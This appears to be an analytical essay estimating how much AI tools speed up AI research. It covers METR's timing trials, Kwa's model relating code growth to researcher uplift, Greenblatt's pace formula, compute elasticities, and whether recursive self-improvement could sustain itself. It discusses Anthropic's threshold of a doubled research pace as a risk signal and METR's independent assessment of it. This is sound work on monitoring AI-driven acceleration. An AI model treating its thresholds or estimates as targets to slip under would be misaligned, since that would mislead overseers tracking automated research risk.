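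The simplest explanation is that much of the additional work has little value. That would fit with the modest growth in software releases and the failure of the two research agents. But steady progress can also hide a large increase in useful research if ideas are getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, the index might have slowed down without the additional work.

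For this to be the whole explanation, ideas in AI would have to be getting harder to find about ten times as fast as they did for chips. The 18-fold increase for chips over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, and at that rate ideas take about 20 years to become four times harder to find. The median member of Anthropic's research teams estimated in March 2026 that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and most of that gain had probably come within two years.

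That is possible, because AI research has expanded much faster than chip research did, and in Kortum's search model the difficulty depends on the amount of research already done. Even so, a sudden increase in research should show in the index for a while. Suppose the total amount of research ever done would double every year without AI tools, and each doubling adds 15 points to the index. If the tools suddenly made each year's research four times as large, the index would rise by about 35 points in the first year, 21 in the second and 17 in the third, with later yearly gains approaching 15. A gradual increase in research would raise the yearly gains by less, but for longer.

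The index shows no clear bump of this kind in 2026. Useful research may therefore have grown by much less than a factor of four, or the results may not have appeared yet. An experiment run in the spring may not affect a released model until the following winter, after a long training run and months of testing. Agent use at OpenAI grew fastest between May and October 2026, too recently for most of the effects to have reached the public.

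Growth in compute also makes the comparison harder. If compute grew faster than before, larger training runs could account for more of the 14 to 16 points, and the researchers' work for less. If it grew more slowly, better research may have made up the difference. Points are also hard to compare across years, because a point gained in 2026 may have taken more or less research than one gained in 2024.

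## From a larger output to a speedup estimate

A randomised trial of how much AI speeds people up measures only how fast they finish a given list of tasks. People may use AI on a random half of the tasks, and researchers compare the times. If people respond to AI mainly by doing more work, most of the response happens outside the trial.

### Timing a list of tasks

METR (2026) reports on two trials of this kind. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI on tasks they had chosen from their own projects. AI tools have since improved so much that this result is mainly of historical interest. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers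 took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither figure is clearly different from zero.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers kept some of the tasks that suited AI best out of the trial. In a METR survey, 30 to 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the time for the whole list by 48%. If the developer holds back the long task, the measured saving is only 25%.

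The 20-hour task belongs in that calculation only if the developer would have done it without AI. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks, choosing ones that suited AI agents. METR warns that differences in time may then not represent differences in value. A task can also grow while someone is doing it. Some developers produced different amounts of documentation and testing depending on whether they could use AI. If someone saves an hour with AI and spends it on tests they would otherwise have skipped, the trial records no speedup.

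METR is considering several new trial designs. If it gave everyone the same tasks, developers could no longer choose which ones to submit, but the trial would still measure only their speed on those tasks. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, then compare everything the two groups produced, including additional work. But it expects that more developers would refuse to take part and that the effect would be harder to detect.

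### Working backwards from output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR started from the additional work instead. He took Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in merged code per person and calculated how much more research value each researcher would have to be producing. He presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

Let M be the factor by which the amount of code has grown and β the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa begins with a general version of METR's square-root rule and assumes that AI gives no help with other work:

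**researcher uplift = M^β**

He sets β at one half, roughly the median value suggested by the people he asked. With M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. For a tool that makes coding eight times faster, Amdahl's formula gives 1.78, so letting the workload grow raises the gain from 78% to 183%.

The square-root rule sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work at 1, but nobody knows the true value. Kwa tried other values and calculated, for each, how much faster coding must have become for researchers to choose to write eight times as much code.

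| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed of coding | Coding's share of the week with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, more code does little to make up for a shortage of planning and reading, so researchers with a faster tool spend less time coding. In a 40-hour week, they code for about 7 hours instead of 20, which leaves 13 more hours for other work. To write eight times as much code in those 7 hours, they need a tool that makes coding about 23 times faster. With an elasticity of 2, they code for about 33 hours and have only 7 left for everything else, so the tool needs to make coding only 4.8 times faster. The lower elasticity therefore implies a much faster tool but less valuable code, and these two differences nearly cancel out in the speedup estimate.

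If Kwa had known only that coding was eight times faster, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would have given uplifts of 2.2 and 4.5. Output is a better guide than speed because it already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

The results agree so closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that the elasticity matters least when M is near e², or about 7.4. If code had grown thirtyfold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts of 3.5 and 8.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if output keeps growing.

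Code and other work cannot be perfect complements, with every experiment needing a fixed amount of each. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, from 20 hours to 40, and would need only twice as much code. M could not exceed 2 unless AI also sped up the other work, and an M of 8 would require that work to go at least four times faster. An elasticity of 0.3 is possible in principle, but coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take less than an hour and a half a week, which Kwa finds implausible. He suggests that Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

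The estimate is much more sensitive to β. An eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 1.87 if coding took 30% of the week before AI, and 4.29 if it took 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

### Whether the new code is as valuable as the old

All of these figures count a line of code written now as equal to one written before AI. Kwa relaxes this assumption in a second model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In this model, if researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold increase in total code implies that low-stakes code is now 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Researchers write about 12 times as much low-stakes code and about 4 times as much high-stakes code, and the uplift falls to 2.49. For the other divisions he considers plausible,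 the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate, though he calls it sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code, which gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 in his second model. But Kwa points out that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Longer code probably explains little of that rise, because AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025 and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier. He concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

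Some of the code may also be barely useful, as with Cadillac tasks such as the diagram people at METR built of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa argues that such code must be worth at least the time people now spend on it. But if AI makes it 25 times faster to write, code that would have taken an hour takes 2.4 minutes, so it could be worth as little as 4% as much as code that people would have written by hand. If half of the present code were worthless, useful code would have grown only fourfold and the uplift would fall to 2.

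Even this minimum assumes that people choose the work that most advances their research, but they may also write code because they enjoy it. Kwa calls his assumption somewhat dubious and thinks the resulting error probably grows as AI tools improve. He expects the error to have only a secondary effect on output but has not measured it.

These problems can occur together. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be around 2.5-fold, and the uplift about 1.6. Rush agreed that a doubling was plausible but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

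Researchers also use AI for work other than coding, and leaving this out biases the estimate downward. If AI made that other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, which is reasonable if at least half of the additional code is useful. Anthropic could check this by assessing a sample of its merged changes.

### From researcher uplift to research pace

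Even if every researcher produces 2.83 times as much, a laboratory will probably not progress 2.83 times as fast, because its compute has not grown to match. Kwa converts his estimate with weights that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

**research pace = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45**

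If researcher uplift and compute both double, so does the research pace. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives a pace of 1.77, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5.

Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and finds a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. He also thinks about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The last column of the table allows for this, using a labour weight of 0.55.

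| Researcher uplift | Pace with labour weight 0.3 | Pace with labour weight 0.55 | Pace with labour weight 0.7 | AI progress including larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess in April 2026) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 (median answer of Anthropic's research staff) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

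Greenblatt defines uplift as how much faster a company's staff would have to work, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. This is stricter than METR's uplift on new tasks. It also differs from the number of extra employees the company would need, because ten times as many people are worth less than the same people working ten times as fast.

In practice, compute is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times faster each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times faster, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two.

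### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI progress, caused by AI, as a threshold for assessing the risks of automated research. In April 2026, the company said it was well short of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling caused by AI.

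Kwa's estimate is compatible with these statements. With an uplift of 2.83 per researcher, research moves 1.77 times as fast, and AI progress, which also depends on larger training runs, moves about 1.5 times as fast. A company could truthfully say both that its researchers produce more than twice as much and that its progress has not doubled.

Another of Anthropic's claims from April is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's weights. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. With Greenblatt's weights, a 40-fold uplift would make AI progress more than five times faster. For it only to double progress, the weight on labour would have to be about 0.2 to 0.25. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic either has an unpublished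 model or doesn't think its survey measures uplift in any precise sense.

In November, METR's investigation of Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, which put the company much closer to the threshold. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate of the speedup as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. A few days after METR's report, Anthropic still judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had not crossed the threshold. Zvi argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this, although he notes that METR's estimate refers to a different internal model.

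Progress twice as fast as a year ago would not necessarily meet Anthropic's definition, because new processors and additional staff may have contributed. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if METR's range is just under 2 to 3, Zvi is right that it does not support a confident denial.

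### How far labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. The elasticity in Kwa's table is between code and the same researcher's other work, so the growth in code at Anthropic is not evidence of whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so if it can easily replace labour, the companies should have greatly increased the compute they used per employee. Whitfill and Wu's estimate, from 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

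Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of AI models. A test on a model near the size of the best available one takes far more computation than it used to, so each test became more expensive even as processors got cheaper. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

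With Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of 2.58, a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a research pace of 1.92. With an elasticity of zero and no additional experiments, the pace does not change. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible both with research going almost twice as fast and with no speedup.

The data are also weak. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from people in operations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

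Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which result is correct. An elasticity of zero seems too low, since researchers can save compute by preventing bugs and running smaller tests. An elasticity of 2.58 may be too high for ideas that work only on large models. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so their data do not show how well AI can replace compute.

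### Whether the speedup can sustain itself

Faster research also produces better AI, which may speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or processors. A research pace of 1.77 is not enough to answer this question, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

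They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In their simplest calculation, the strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

- The percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort increases by 1%. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
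- The number of points gained as algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5 per unit of the natural logarithm, or about 7 points for each tripling of efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. With these values, that requires one additional point on the index to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, each point multiplied the uplift by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. They consider even a fourfold uplift very likely too high, and an average of 15% per point would require more than a ninefold uplift. Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give about 6% per point, or 3% after conversion to research pace.

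That suggests the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If effort has grown faster than they assumed, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase in what each point is worth. In a later note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

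Laboratories could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of recent models, spending on researchers, experiments and agents over time, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also propose experiments that would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. These would be expensive, so laboratories could instead ask managers how much progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If Greenblatt's weights are right and extra staff are as useful as faster staff, the answers should be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2 times as much as now.

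### Matching the measure to the question

Since a single increase in output can support several different speedup figures, anyone reporting one has to choose the measure that fits the question.

| Question | Measure | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Do researchers finish the same tasks sooner? | Uplift on old tasks, from timing a list of pre-AI tasks with and without AI | Letting people leave out tasks they don't want to do by hand, or treating the result as the whole gain |
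| How much more valuable research does each researcher produce? | Researcher uplift, from the growth in useful output and coding's share of time before AI | Counting lines of code, or the old time cost of new tasks, as value |
| How much faster does the organisation progress because of AI? | Research pace, from researcher uplift with compute held constant | Quoting researcher uplift as the organisation's pace, or crediting AI with gains from new processors |
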